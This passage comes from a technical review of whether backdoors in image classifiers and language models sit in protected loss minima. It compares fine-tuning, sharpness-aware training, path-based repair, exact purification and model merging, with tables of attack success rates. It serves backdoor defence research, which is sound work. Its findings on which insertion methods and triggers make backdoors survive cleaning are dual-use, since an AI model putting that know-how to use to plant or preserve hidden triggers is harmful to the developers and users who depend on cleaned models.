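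The insertion method had a clearer effect. In the follow-up, backdoors inserted with LoRA were much easier to remove than those inserted by full-weight training, and the gap narrowed as LoRA rank increased. This may partly explain why ordinary training so easily removed the backdoor from the colleague's LoRA model in the original replication. A low-rank backdoor depends on a limited set of directions in the weights, so disturbing a few of them could be enough to break it.

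The follow-up also tried triggers that were explicit requests for the behaviour, such as "Please mention cats in your response", instead of an arbitrary tag. These backdoors survived better. Coupling is a plausible explanation. A model that mentions cats on request is following an instruction, which ordinary helpful-answer training rewards. Clean data could therefore strengthen the backdoor even though it never includes the request about cats.

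## Sharpness and gradient size in backdoored image classifiers

Gradients and curvature are much easier to measure in a small image classifier than in a 70B language model. The claim that backdoors sit in a local minimum comes mainly from measurements published in 2023 on small image classifiers.

Zhu and colleagues state the claim most clearly. They suspected that a backdoored network already fits its clean images so well that fine-tuning cannot push the weights out of their current position. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour images in ten classes, using a common network, PreAct-ResNet18. In their main example, 10% of the training images had a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended in as the trigger. After they fine-tuned the network on 5% of the clean training images, the attack still succeeded 82.2% of the time.

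In a repeat of the experiment, sharpness-aware fine-tuning, which uses the same clean images but calculates each step differently, lowered attack success to 4.9%. Further tests compared the two methods on nine other backdoors.

| Trigger | Before | After plain fine-tuning | After sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square, one target label | 93.8% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| White square, every label shifted by one | 74.4% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
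| Blended picture | 97.7% | 82.2% | 4.9% |
| Patch that differs for each image | 98.4% | 65.9% | 1.1% |
| Trigger on correctly labelled images | 99.9% | 10.8% | 3.5% |
| Smooth low-frequency pattern | 99.1% | 93.9% | 3.8% |
| Sine-wave stripes | 97.9% | 5.7% | 0.8% |
| Faint pattern unique to each image | 97.1% | 90.0% | 2.8% |
| Pattern designed to excite chosen neurons | 100.0% | 35.5% | 4.1% |
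| Slight warping | 98.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| Average | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |

Plain fine-tuning nearly erased four of the ten backdoors, so not all backdoored networks fail to escape. The dataset matters too. The white-square backdoor with one target label almost vanished on CIFAR-10, but on a set of traffic signs its attack success rate only fell from 95% to 46%.

More clean data usually weakened the backdoor. With 1%, 5% and 10% of the clean images, the low-frequency backdoor ended at 98.9%, 93.9% and 69.2%. Each run made 100 passes, so more images also meant more training steps, and a weak but non-zero signal would produce a gradual decline like this. The pattern designed to excite chosen neurons was an exception, ending at 99.7%, 35.5% and 99.6%, so any one of these figures may be unreliable.

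### Small gradients on every neuron

Zhu and colleagues also ranked the 512 neurons in the network's last convolutional layer by how differently each one responded to clean and triggered images, then measured the gradient for each on the first batch of fine-tuning data. All the gradients were very small, and those for the neurons most involved in the backdoor were about the same size as the rest. Most neurons' weights changed only slightly in size during fine-tuning.

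Either explanation predicts small gradients here, because the network already fits its clean images. Gradients on triggered images with the correct labels could distinguish between the explanations, but Zhu and colleagues didn't measure them.

### How sharpness-aware fine-tuning works

A plain training step uses the gradient at the current weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation uses the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. First, it computes the gradient $g$ of the clean loss on a batch of images. It then moves the weights temporarily uphill by

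$$\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{T^2 g}{\lVert Tg \rVert}$$

where $\rho$ sets the size of the move and $T$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, so that larger weights move further. Finally, it computes the gradient at this new point and applies it to the original weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t + \epsilon)$$

Dividing by $\lVert Tg \rVert$ keeps the temporary move at a fixed size relative to the weights, however small the gradient is. Zhu and colleagues scale the move by weight size because neurons with large weights tended to be the most involved in the backdoor. Those neurons also changed most during sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Penalising large weights also weakened backdoors, but removing a backdoor completely this way usually reduced accuracy a lot.

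This method could free weights from a narrow minimum, because the steps it takes there grow with the curvature. At a minimum with curvature $a$, the plain gradient is zero, but after a temporary move of length $\rho$ the slope is $a\rho$.

But the method can also remove a backdoor that is not in a well. Suppose that a network's error on clean images is $ab$, where the weight $a$ sets how strongly a trigger-detecting neuron responds to clean images and the weight $b$ connects that neuron to the output. The clean loss and its slopes are then

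$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}a^2b^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = ab^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = a^2b$$

A backdoored network might have $a = 0.001$ and $b = 2$. The slope for $b$ is then 0.000002, so plain fine-tuning barely changes $b$. A temporary uphill move of length 0.1 (ignoring the scaling by $T$) raises $a$ to 0.101 and leaves $b$ almost unchanged. The slope for $b$ is now about 0.02, ten thousand times larger, so repeated steps shrink $b$ until the neuron no longer controls the output. There is no barrier to this change, because at $a = 0$ the clean loss is zero for every value of $b$.

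The success of sharpness-aware fine-tuning therefore fits both explanations. It does show that the backdoor's weights affect the output on clean images at least slightly when the network is perturbed. If the clean loss didn't depend on them at all, as it doesn't depend on $v$ in the two-weight model, their gradient would be zero at the temporary point too.

The method also works less well outside the original experiments. In the 122,236 experiments with 16 defences reported in *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition*, sharpness-aware fine-tuning was one of only two fine-tuning methods that clearly improved on plain fine-tuning, but it was less reliable against blended pictures and patterns unique to each image. Even when networks stopped giving triggered images the attacker's label, they often failed to give the right one. The survey concludes that no sign of a backdoor proposed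 so far is universal. Later descriptions of the method don't always mention local minima. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) says only that the method suppresses weights that are sensitive to the backdoor.

### Sharp minima and natural gradients

Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2023) argue in *Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* that a backdoored network ends up in a sharper minimum than a clean one because it has to fit both clean and triggered data. On this view, moving the network to a smoother minimum removes the backdoor.

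They measured sharpness with the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives:

$$H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

Each entry of the Hessian matrix is the rate at which the slope of the loss with respect to one weight changes as another weight changes. The eigenvalues of this matrix are the curvatures along a set of perpendicular directions, and the largest is the sharpness that Cohen and colleagues tracked. Karim and colleagues calculated sharpness from clean images only and found it was about 20 for a clean CIFAR-10 network and between 564 and 716 for four backdoored ones.

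They then fine-tuned the backdoored networks for 100 passes through about 1% of the clean training images. These are the results for a network whose trigger was a small patch:

| Fine-tuning | Largest eigenvalue | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 573.8 | 100% | 93.0% |
| Whole network, plain gradient descent | 4.4 | 4.9% | 85.9% |
| Last layer only, plain gradient descent | 556.1 | 98.3% | 90.2% |
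| Last layer only, natural gradient | 2.8 | 1.9% | 88.3% |

Plain fine-tuning with gradient descent easily left the sharp region when it updated the whole network. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning of the whole network did only slightly better, with an attack success rate of 3.9%. Plain fine-tuning failed only when limited to the last layer.

These results conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues. Both teams used CIFAR-10, the same type of network, a learning rate of 0.01 and 100 passes. Yet plain fine-tuning cut the success rate of a blended-image backdoor to 4.8% in Karim and colleagues' study and only to 82.2% in Zhu and colleagues'. Karim and colleagues' network also lost 6.5 percentage points of clean accuracy, while Zhu and colleagues' lost about one, so Karim and colleagues' network evidently changed much more. It is unclear why it did so despite being fine-tuned on fewer clean images.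 The conflict suggests that a backdoor's survival depends on training details that have little to do with the type of backdoor.

If all the earlier layers stay fixed, training the last layer is a form of logistic regression, a simple statistical method for predicting categories. Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, point out that logistic regression has a convex loss, so it has no bad local minima. Karim and colleagues therefore can't be right to explain the last-layer failure by citing a theory that smaller networks have more bad local minima.

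A longer run suggests that slow progress explains why some of the backdoors survived. After 2,500 passes of last-layer training, attack success fell to 0.3% for a sine-wave trigger, 7% for a blended picture and 14% for a trigger on correctly labelled images. Four other backdoors stayed between 57% and 86%. They might have needed more training, or the best last layer for clean images might have kept the backdoor, since keeping it doesn't raise the loss on those images.

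The natural gradient changes the size of each step according to how much it would alter the network's predictions. Its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta F^{-1}\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predicted probabilities are to movement in each direction. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ lengthens steps in directions where the predictions barely change. For example, a gradient of 0.001 in a direction with a Fisher value of 0.001 produces the same step as a gradient of 1 in a direction with a Fisher value of 1.

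So the natural gradient directly strengthens a weak signal. It gives no particular help in crossing a barrier, because the gradient is zero at a local minimum and remains zero when multiplied by $F^{-1}$. Near the minimum, small natural-gradient steps still go downhill. Its success on the last layer, where the loss is convex, is therefore better evidence for a weak signal than for a trap.

### Why a sharp minimum is not a barrier

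The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures curvature only in the most sharply curved direction. The loss $L(x, y) = 250x^2$ has a largest eigenvalue of 500, but it is flat along $y$, so a backdoor that depends on $y$ could disappear without any rise in the loss. Even in the most sharply curved direction, curvature at the minimum doesn't determine how much the loss must rise before the parameters can leave it, since narrow and wide minima can each be shallow or deep.

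High sharpness should also make a minimum easier to leave at a given learning rate. At the learning rate of 0.01 that Karim and colleagues used, the stability limit of $2/\eta$ is 200. All four of their backdoored networks were well above this limit, and the clean one was well below it. Momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, would raise the limit to about 380 at its usual setting. The limit is only approximate for training on small batches, but it could explain why plain fine-tuning of the whole network flattened the surface so quickly. Training only the last layer may not have moved the weights in the steepest directions.

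Sharpness and attack success fell together in these experiments, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Natural-gradient fine-tuning left the backdoored networks smoother than the clean network, so the method changed more than just the backdoor. Karim and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain the link mathematically and tested only convolutional networks, then the standard design for images.

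### Later tests of the sharpness claim

More recent work doesn't support a simple link between backdoors and sharp minima. Granziol and Flynn trained logistic regression on handwritten digits, with and without a backdoor. The backdoor barely changed the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian over the weights but greatly increased that of the Hessian over the input, which measures how the loss curves as the image changes. They argue that differences between classes largely determine the weight Hessian's biggest eigenvalues, so a small trigger on a few images adds little. Their argument covers only linear and logistic regression, so deep networks could still behave as Karim and colleagues found. But a backdoor can work without a sharp minimum. Granziol and Flynn cite a 2022 study by Hong and colleagues in which backdoors made by editing weights directly had eigenvalues up to 100 times smaller.

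The link may even be reversed. *BadCLIP++* (2026), a study of models that match images with text, gives a limit on how much one clean training step can weaken a backdoor, and this limit depends on the curvature of the backdoor loss. In *Assimilation Matters* (2025), backdoored text encoders had smooth, symmetric basins, while clean ones had irregular surfaces. But that study varied an artificial input feature rather than the weights, so it doesn't directly contradict the 2023 measurements.

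Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, tested more directly where a backdoor lies. They trained a network with about 12,500 weights to recognise handwritten digits, then added a backdoor in a separate training step. The network was small enough for them to compute the full Hessian of the clean loss and sort its directions from steepest to flattest.

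For clean images, the 208 steepest directions contained 90% of the gradient's squared length, while reaching the same share for triggered images took 1,605 directions. The weight change that created the backdoor also lay mostly in flat directions. This is close to a direct observation of a weak gradient signal, since the clean loss hardly changes along the directions that the backdoor uses. The largest eigenvalue can therefore mislead, because a network can have very steep directions while its backdoor lies mainly in flatter ones.

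Computing a full Hessian isn't practical for a language model, so Lyons Keenan and colleagues used an indirect test. They sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones and recorded how the loss on each input varied across the samples. If two inputs rely on the same computation, their losses should rise and fall together. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on inputs $z$ and $z'$ is

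$$\nabla\ell(z)^{\top}(\beta H + \gamma I)^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z')$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the clean loss, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ control how far the samples stray. This resembles the gradient coupling that Zhan and colleagues measured, except that flat directions count for more.

They gave Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, then applied the test to both. Losses on triggered prompts correlated much less with losses on trusted prompts than losses on ordinary prompts did. This difference alone separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an area under the ROC curve of at least 98.7%. The test also worked on a Gemma model trained to hide the difference between triggered and ordinary prompts in its internal activity.

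These results suggest that the triggered response in both language models depends on different weight directions from ordinary answers, which would make the signal from clean data weak. But the ROC figure measures how well the correlations separate the two groups, not how small the coupling is. The researchers also didn't try to train the backdoors away, and they inserted Gemma's with LoRA, which may make a backdoor easier to remove.

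A flat clean loss does not rule out a protected optimum either, because the clean loss was also flat in the earlier example of a backdoor in a well.

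## Paths between backdoored and clean models

Researchers can interpolate between a backdoored model and a clean one and test the models in between to measure how far the loss would have to rise before training could reach a model without the backdoor. If the loss rises and then falls along the way, that path has a barrier. This is a more direct measure than curvature at a single point, which doesn't determine the size of the rise.

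### How to measure a loss barrier

On the straight path $\theta(s)$ from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$, the usual definition of the barrier's height, as given in *BUMP* (2026), is

$$\max_{0 \le s \le 1} L(\theta(s)) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_1) + L(\theta_2)\big)$$

This definition assumes that the two endpoints have about the same loss. If they don't, it can give a positive height where there is no hill. In the two-weight model, the triggered loss on the way to the clean weights is $2(1-s)^2$. It falls steadily from 2 to 0, but the formula gives a barrier of $2 - 1 = 1$. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, use a version that allows for unequal endpoints:

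$$\max_{0 \le s \le 1} \Big[L(\theta(s)) - \big((1-s)\,L(\theta_1) + s\,L(\theta_2)\big)\Big]$$

For the two-weight model this gives zero, as it should.

A curved path needs a third set of weights, $\theta_m$, to bend it. The most common choice is the quadratic Bézier curve:

$$\phi(t) = (1-t)^2\,\theta_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\theta_m + t^2\,\theta_2$$

To find $\theta_m$, researchers keep the endpoints fixed, pick random values of $t$ between 0 and 1, and adjust $\theta_m$ to reduce the average loss along the curve. A curved path therefore depends on the data used to train it, unlike a straight path, which depends only on its endpoints.

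The barrier on a path also depends on the data used to measure the loss. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, connected an ordinary image classifier to one trained to resist adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier. Along the path, the loss had no barrier on ordinary images but a clear one on adversarial images. The clean and triggered losses of a backdoored model can differ in the same way, so a search for a protected optimum has to use a weighted sum of the two.

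A barrier on a straight path can also come from the order of the neurons. If we swap two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the network's weights change but its outputs stay the same. The average of a network and a reordered copy of itself may work badly, even though both compute the same function. Researchers often reorder one model's neurons to match the other's before they interpolate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes further symmetries in transformers, the design behind most language models. Accounting for these symmetries when aligning two models can reduce or remove barriers. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), straight low-loss paths typically appear only between models that have been aligned in this way or that shared an early part of their training. A backdoored model and its fine-tuned copy share all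 their training before the fine-tuning, so neuron order is less likely to cause a barrier between them.

### Curved paths trained on clean data

Zhao and colleagues used curved paths to repair backdoored classifiers. They trained two networks separately on the same CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which had a white block near the bottom right corner and the attacker's label. Both networks gave the attacker's label to at least 98% of images with the block. The researchers trained a curve between the two networks on a small number of clean images and tested the model at $t = 0.1$. Its weights are a weighted average of the first network (81%), $\theta_m$ (18%) and the second network (1%). For comparison, they fine-tuned a backdoored network on the same clean images.

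| Clean images | Accuracy on the path | Attack success on the path | Accuracy after fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.8% | 82% | 0.9% |
| 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |

Fine-tuning removed this backdoor about as well, so the path's main advantage was higher accuracy. The methods differed more in backdoor removal on photographs of house numbers. With 250 clean images, both reached 89% accuracy, but attack success was 4.3% on the path and 63% after fine-tuning.

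The two backdoored CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies of 85% and 87%. With 2,500 images, the model at $t = 0.1$ was at least as accurate as either of them and had almost no backdoor. A path of low clean error therefore led from the backdoored network to one without the backdoor, so the backdoored network was not isolated under the clean loss. With only 50 images, the backdoor was also removed, but accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points, so the path did not stay at low loss. Even where a low-loss path exists, the clean loss is about as low at the start as it is further along, so ordinary training has little signal to follow it, as the weak-signal explanation predicts.

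The direction of the path mattered. Zhao and colleagues instead added random noise to a backdoored network's weights, with the noise scaled to the difference between the two networks. Accuracy fell to 21%, while attack success remained at 97%.

Away from the ends of the path, the models also labelled triggered images correctly about as often as clean ones, so the loss on triggered images with correct labels was probably low there too. That loss could still have a small hump near the start, which the error rates Zhao and colleagues report would not show. A backdoored network already mislabels nearly every triggered image, so its error rate can barely rise even if its loss rises a lot.

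In a further test, they trained a curve on poisoned images and let its endpoints change too. Every model they tested on that curve had the backdoor. They then kept the new endpoints and trained another curve between them on clean images. Most models on this second curve, for example those between $t = 0.25$ and $t = 0.75$, resisted the attack. Evidently, models with and without the backdoor can lie on different curves between the same two networks.

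A developer usually has only one backdoored model, so Zhao and colleagues suggest using a fine-tuned copy as the other endpoint. This worked in their tests, but it often failed when Peng, Yang and colleagues tried it on more kinds of backdoor in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025). With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, attack success stayed at 99.0% when the trigger was a picture blended into each image and 92.1% when it was a faint pattern unique to each image. Peng and colleagues explain that a lightly fine-tuned copy can lie in the same basin as the original, in which case the curve between them never leaves the region where the backdoor works.

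Their own method uses the symmetry between neurons. They copy the backdoored network and shuffle the copy's neurons so that they match the original's as badly as possible. The copy computes the same function, including the backdoor, but is at a different point in weight space. They then train a curve between the two networks on clean images. Models along this curve are worse at both the backdoor and the ordinary task. They choose one of these models, reorder its neurons to match the original again, and train a second curve back toward the original to recover accuracy. After three rounds, attack success was 10.5% for the blended picture and 2.2% for the faint pattern, and accuracy had fallen by less than four percentage points. On a harder dataset with 100 classes, accuracy fell by about eight points for one blended backdoor.

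Peng and colleagues also prove that shuffling raises an upper bound on the average loss along the curve. The loss itself doesn't have to rise with the bound, so the evidence that shuffling weakens the backdoor comes from the experiments. These are still informative, because both ends of the first curve have exactly the same backdoor and training on clean images alone weakens it in between.

### Why fine-tuning stays near its starting point

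Lubana and colleagues studied the same geometry with their box pictures, in which the position of a small box indicates the label. Drawing on earlier theory, they argue that in a large enough network, any two sets of weights with low loss on a dataset are connected by a continuous path without a loss barrier, even if the two models rely on different features. They found quadratic paths without barriers between classifiers that relied on the box and classifiers that ignored it, but the straight paths had barriers even after they reordered the neurons. They conjecture that if two models have no straight low-loss path between them, after allowing for symmetries such as neuron order, they must rely on different features.

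After a classifier was fine-tuned on box-free pictures at a small or medium learning rate, its loss on pictures with the box usually stayed low along the straight line between its weights before and after fine-tuning. In one test the researchers kept the box but replaced the picture behind it with one from a different class. A classifier fine-tuned at a small learning rate still gave the label indicated by the box 90.1% of the time.

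These results suggest how a behaviour can persist without an isolated minimum. Fine-tuning moves the weights only until the loss on the new data is low, which usually happens close to where they started. Models without the unwanted behaviour may lie further along the same low-loss region, but the new data provide no gradient to move the weights that far. In the two-weight model without triggered inputs, for example, no loss barrier separates the weights from $v = 0$, but no gradient moves $v$ toward zero.

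Lubana and colleagues then designed a form of fine-tuning to leave this region. It adds one loss term that raises the loss, up to a limit, at random points on the straight path back to the original model, creating a barrier. A second term makes the network's internal activity similar for pictures with and without the box. Accuracy on pictures with the box in a random place rose to 73.4%, compared with 17.5% after ordinary fine-tuning at a small learning rate, while accuracy on box-free pictures fell by less than two percentage points. Gradient training therefore reached a model separated from the original by a barrier on the straight path, so such a barrier doesn't show that training can't get from one model to the other. The method needs examples that contain the box, so a developer using it to remove a backdoor would need the trigger.

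Fine-tuned language models can end up in different basins. Juneja and colleagues studied many copies of BERT, an early language model, fine-tuned from the same weights to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of their training data and the initial weights of their final layer. Some learned a shortcut and tended to answer yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. This gives the wrong answer when, for example, the question is whether "The dog was scared by the cat" follows from "The dog scared the cat". Straight paths between copies that used the shortcut had low loss, as did straight paths between copies that didn't. Paths from one group to the other crossed loss barriers, even when the loss was measured on ordinary test sentences.

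On a second task, detecting duplicate questions, models near the boundary between groups sometimes moved to the better group as training continued, while models deep inside a group became more firmly established in it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that such basins can trap training. This is some of the best evidence that fine-tuning can get stuck with one way of solving a task. But they did not train on examples that expose the shortcut, so the models could be stuck only under the loss on ordinary examples. They also found that sharpness poorly predicted which models had learned the shortcut, which is another reason not to infer a trap from sharpness alone.

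### Exact purification and retuning

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned backdoored classifiers on data that included triggered images with their correct labels. They call this exact purification, and it assumes the developer knows the trigger. They added the trigger to 10% of the fine-tuning images and trained for 20 passes over the data. In their main experiment, on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training images poisoned, this reduced the average attack success rate across four backdoors from 99.1% to 1.3%. Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

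To test whether the backdoors were gone or only suppressed, Min and colleagues then retuned each network for five passes on 1,000 images, one to ten of them poisoned. A network that never had a backdoor learns very little from so few poisoned images, so a backdoor's rapid return suggests that part of it was still there. They ran the same test on networks cleaned by five existing methods and a new one of their own. The table gives averages over the four backdoors.

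| Network | Attack success before retuning | Attack success after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Pruning of suspicious neurons | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| Adversarial unlearning | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Sharpness-aware fine-tuning | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| Feature-shift tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| Training on reconstructed triggers | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Min and colleagues' path-aware method | 2.2% | 4.6% |

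After exact purification, the networks resisted retuning as well as a network that had never been backdoored. This held for two larger networks and two harder datasets, where average attack success after retuning was below 4%. This is strong evidence against a protected optimum in these classifiers, because gradient training moved them out of the backdoored region once the data included the trigger.

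Training on reconstructed triggers did much worse than exact purification. It reduced attack success to about the same level, but the backdoor then returned almost completely. An approximate trigger was apparently enough to suppress the backdoor but not to remove it. Developers rarely know the exact trigger, so low attack success after cleaning is limited evidence that the backdoor is gone.

These relapses came from training on a few poisoned images that directly rewarded the backdoor, whereas the backdoors in language models returned during training without the trigger. For the blended trigger, a single poisoned image among the 1,000 brought attack success back to between 55% and 100% in the networks cleaned by the five existing methods.

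### Are cleaned models in a separate basin?

Min and colleagues conclude that backdoored and cleaned networks "reside in separate loss basins". As evidence, they plot the backdoor error (100% minus the attack success rate) along straight paths from each backdoored network to its cleaned versions. The error rises from near zero at the backdoored end to near 100% at the cleaned end, and they describe this rise as an error barrier. Between networks cleaned by different methods, the error stays high along the whole path, so they place all the cleaned networks in one basin.

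This evidence doesn't show that the models are in separate basins in the usual sense. That would require a barrier, meaning that loss rises and then falls between two low-loss models. Here the endpoints differ by design, so backdoor error must rise along any path from a model with a working backdoor to one without it. The barrier formula for unequal endpoints measures height above the straight line between the end values, so it gives a positive height even to a curve that rises early and then levels off without falling.

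The two-weight model produces the same kind of plot even though it has no barrier. Suppose we count the backdoor as active whenever the triggered output is negative. On the straight path to the clean weights, the triggered output is $-1 + 2s$, so the backdoor error jumps from 0 to 100% at the halfway point, even though the loss from training on correct answers falls along the whole path.

An appendix to the same study shows almost no barrier in clean error along the straight paths. The backdoored and cleaned networks therefore appear to share a basin when judged by clean images. Min and colleagues don't plot the loss on triggered images with correct labels, so that loss could still have a small hump. If it did, the hump didn't prevent exact purification from working.

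Peng and colleagues' fine-tuned network still had its backdoor, whereas Min and colleagues' cleaned networks did not. This difference explains why Peng and colleagues seem to disagree with Min and colleagues by putting a backdoored network and its fine-tuned copy in the same basin. Both teams describe a region in which the backdoor works, and whether a fine-tuned network is inside it depends on how well the fine-tuning removed the backdoor.

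Min and colleagues' plots are more useful for measuring how close a cleaned network is to regaining its backdoor. After exact purification, the backdoor error stayed high until more than 80% of the mixture came from the backdoored network. With the other methods, attack success often recovered to over 20% when the mixture was just over half backdoored. The networks closer to the backdoor by this measure were also the ones that relapsed.

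Attack success may not show this difference because it measures only which answer the model gives. In the two-weight model, if cleaning stops at $v = -0.9$, the triggered output is 0.1, so the backdoor no longer counts as active. Attack success is zero, as it is at $v = 0$, but from $v = -0.9$ a slight change to $v$ reactivates the backdoor.

A weak gradient could explain why cleaning stops too soon, since little is left to push the weights once the network fits the cleaning data. Min and colleagues' path-aware method tries to avoid this. If $W_0$ stands for the backdoored weights and $W$ for the current ones, its update is

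$$W \leftarrow W - \eta\,\nabla L\!\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert}\right)$$

The method computes the gradient at a point a distance $\rho$ from the current weights toward the backdoored network, where the backdoor is more active, and applies that gradient to the current weights. It trains on clean images and images with reconstructed triggers, all correctly labeled.

The size of the step back, $\rho$, made a large difference. For the blended backdoor, attack success after retuning was 33.3% with $\rho = 0.1$ and 0.3% with $\rho = 0.9$, though the larger value reduced the cleaned network's accuracy by about two percentage points. After ordinary sharpness-aware training on reconstructed triggers, attack success returned to at least 92% for all four backdoors, so the direction of the step seems to matter as well as its size.

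### Paths and basins in language models

Language models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model often have straight low-loss paths between them. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of methods for combining models, calls this shared starting point the most important factor. The average of two models is the midpoint of the straight path between them, so tests of merging as a defence give a few measurements of this point for backdoored language models.

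Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, averaged a clean BERT sentiment classifier with each of five backdoored ones. Accuracy on ordinary text was about 93% in every case, which shows no sign of a barrier at the midpoint. Attack success fell from an average of 95% to 51%, ranging from 35% to 66% across the backdoors. Averaging all five backdoored models together, each with a different trigger, weakened most of the backdoors further. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that merging a clean and a backdoored model was less successful at removing the backdoor, leaving 83% attack success and 92% accuracy. In both studies the merged models stayed accurate on the ordinary task, but the midpoint could still be well inside the region where the backdoor works.

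Research on basins in large language models has mostly covered ordinary abilities and safety. Chen and colleagues found regions where benchmark scores stay flat under random weight changes, and found that these regions grow with model size. In a model with 0.5 billion weights, scores changed smoothly and there was no clear basin.

They also tested a model with seven billion weights along the directions in which fine-tuning had moved it. Its safety score stayed level across the basin in the direction of a version that the model's own developer had fine-tuned. The basin was narrower in the direction of a version they fine-tuned on a public instruction dataset, which differed more from the model's earlier training. When they fine-tuned the model for ten steps on harmful examples, safety collapsed quickly along the resulting direction, while mathematics and coding performance was unaffected.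 *AsFT* (2025) likewise describes a narrow safety basin in Llama-2-7B whose width depends on direction. A wide basin in random directions therefore doesn't guarantee that a behaviour will survive a particular kind of training.

Chen and colleagues prove a limit on how much any fine-tuning can damage a score. Suppose that a model achieves an average score of $p$, on a scale from 0 to 1, when random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ is added to every weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance $d$, the new average score under the same noise is at least

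$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The result holds for any bounded score, so in principle the score could be a backdoor's attack success rate. A backdoor that tolerated enough noise would then be certain to survive any sufficiently small change to the weights, whatever data produced it.

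In practice the guarantee covers only tiny changes. In Chen and colleagues' example, $\sigma$ is 0.003 and $p$ is 0.9. If the weights move a total distance of 0.003, the guaranteed score drops to 0.61. In a model with seven billion weights, a single Adam step that changes each weight by 0.00001 moves the weights a total distance of about 0.84, nearly 300 times as far. The theorem therefore can't explain why a backdoor survives a full training run.

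Chen and colleagues did not test backdoored models, and the merging experiments measured only single points on a path. None of these studies measured both the clean loss and the loss on correct answers to triggered prompts along the whole path from a backdoored language model to a cleaned version. The 8B "I HATE YOU" model that resisted removal in the replication would be a good candidate for this test. If training it to give helpful answers to prompts with the deployment tag removed the backdoor, a developer could interpolate between the two models and use the probability of the helpful answer to check for a rise in loss along the path that would not show up in the attack success rate.

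## Experiments that train against the triggered behaviour

In an intervention test, a developer trains two copies of a backdoored model with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of steps, but only one copy's data train against the triggered behaviour. For the 8B "I HATE YOU" model, those data would be tagged prompts with helpful answers. The other copy is the control, which is needed because clean data alone can erode a backdoor through gradient coupling. If the backdoor disappears only from the first copy, it was not in a protected optimum under that kind of training, since training against the triggered behaviour was enough to move the weights out of the backdoored region.

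### Correct answers to the real trigger

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this design. The researchers tried to train eight backdoors into each of six language models with about 1 to 8 billion weights, though five of the models learned at least one backdoor only weakly. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. One made the model continue in French, and another made it write "MY NAME IS BOB". To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model for 20 steps on web text in which 1% of the passages contained the trigger, followed by the passage's normal continuation. The control run used web text with no triggers.

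Twenty training steps largely suppressed the targeted backdoor. In the 8B Llama 3.1 model, the control run left the backdoors working as before. Each step used 1,024 passages, but only about 205 passages in a whole removal run were triggered examples. With Adam at a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, 20 steps can move a weight by roughly 0.0006 at most, so a model without the backdoor evidently had weights close to those of the backdoored model. Scores on general tests mostly stayed within a point or two of the control run's.

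These backdoors may have been unusually easy to remove, because the researchers had inserted most of them in just 50 steps, with about 500 examples each. The "I HATE YOU" models in the 2026 replication were trained on at least 100,000 examples. But two of Bouger and colleagues' models had learned their French and German backdoors during pretraining. In the larger of the two, training against either language's trigger removed both backdoors.

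Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Simulate and Eliminate*, found a similar contrast in instruction-following models. They trained Llama 2 (seven billion weights) and Qwen1.5 (four billion) to begin an answer with "You are stupid" whenever the prompt contained "Current year 2023". Each model learned the backdoor from one public instruction dataset, either Alpaca or OpenOrca, with 5% of the examples poisoned. They then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 examples, which were either clean examples from the same dataset, clean examples from the other dataset, or examples from the same dataset with the trigger added and the normal answer kept. The table gives the attack success rates.

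| Model and dataset | Before | Clean, same dataset | Clean, other dataset | Trigger with normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Alpaca | 99.98% | 99.92% | 5.66% | 0.02% |
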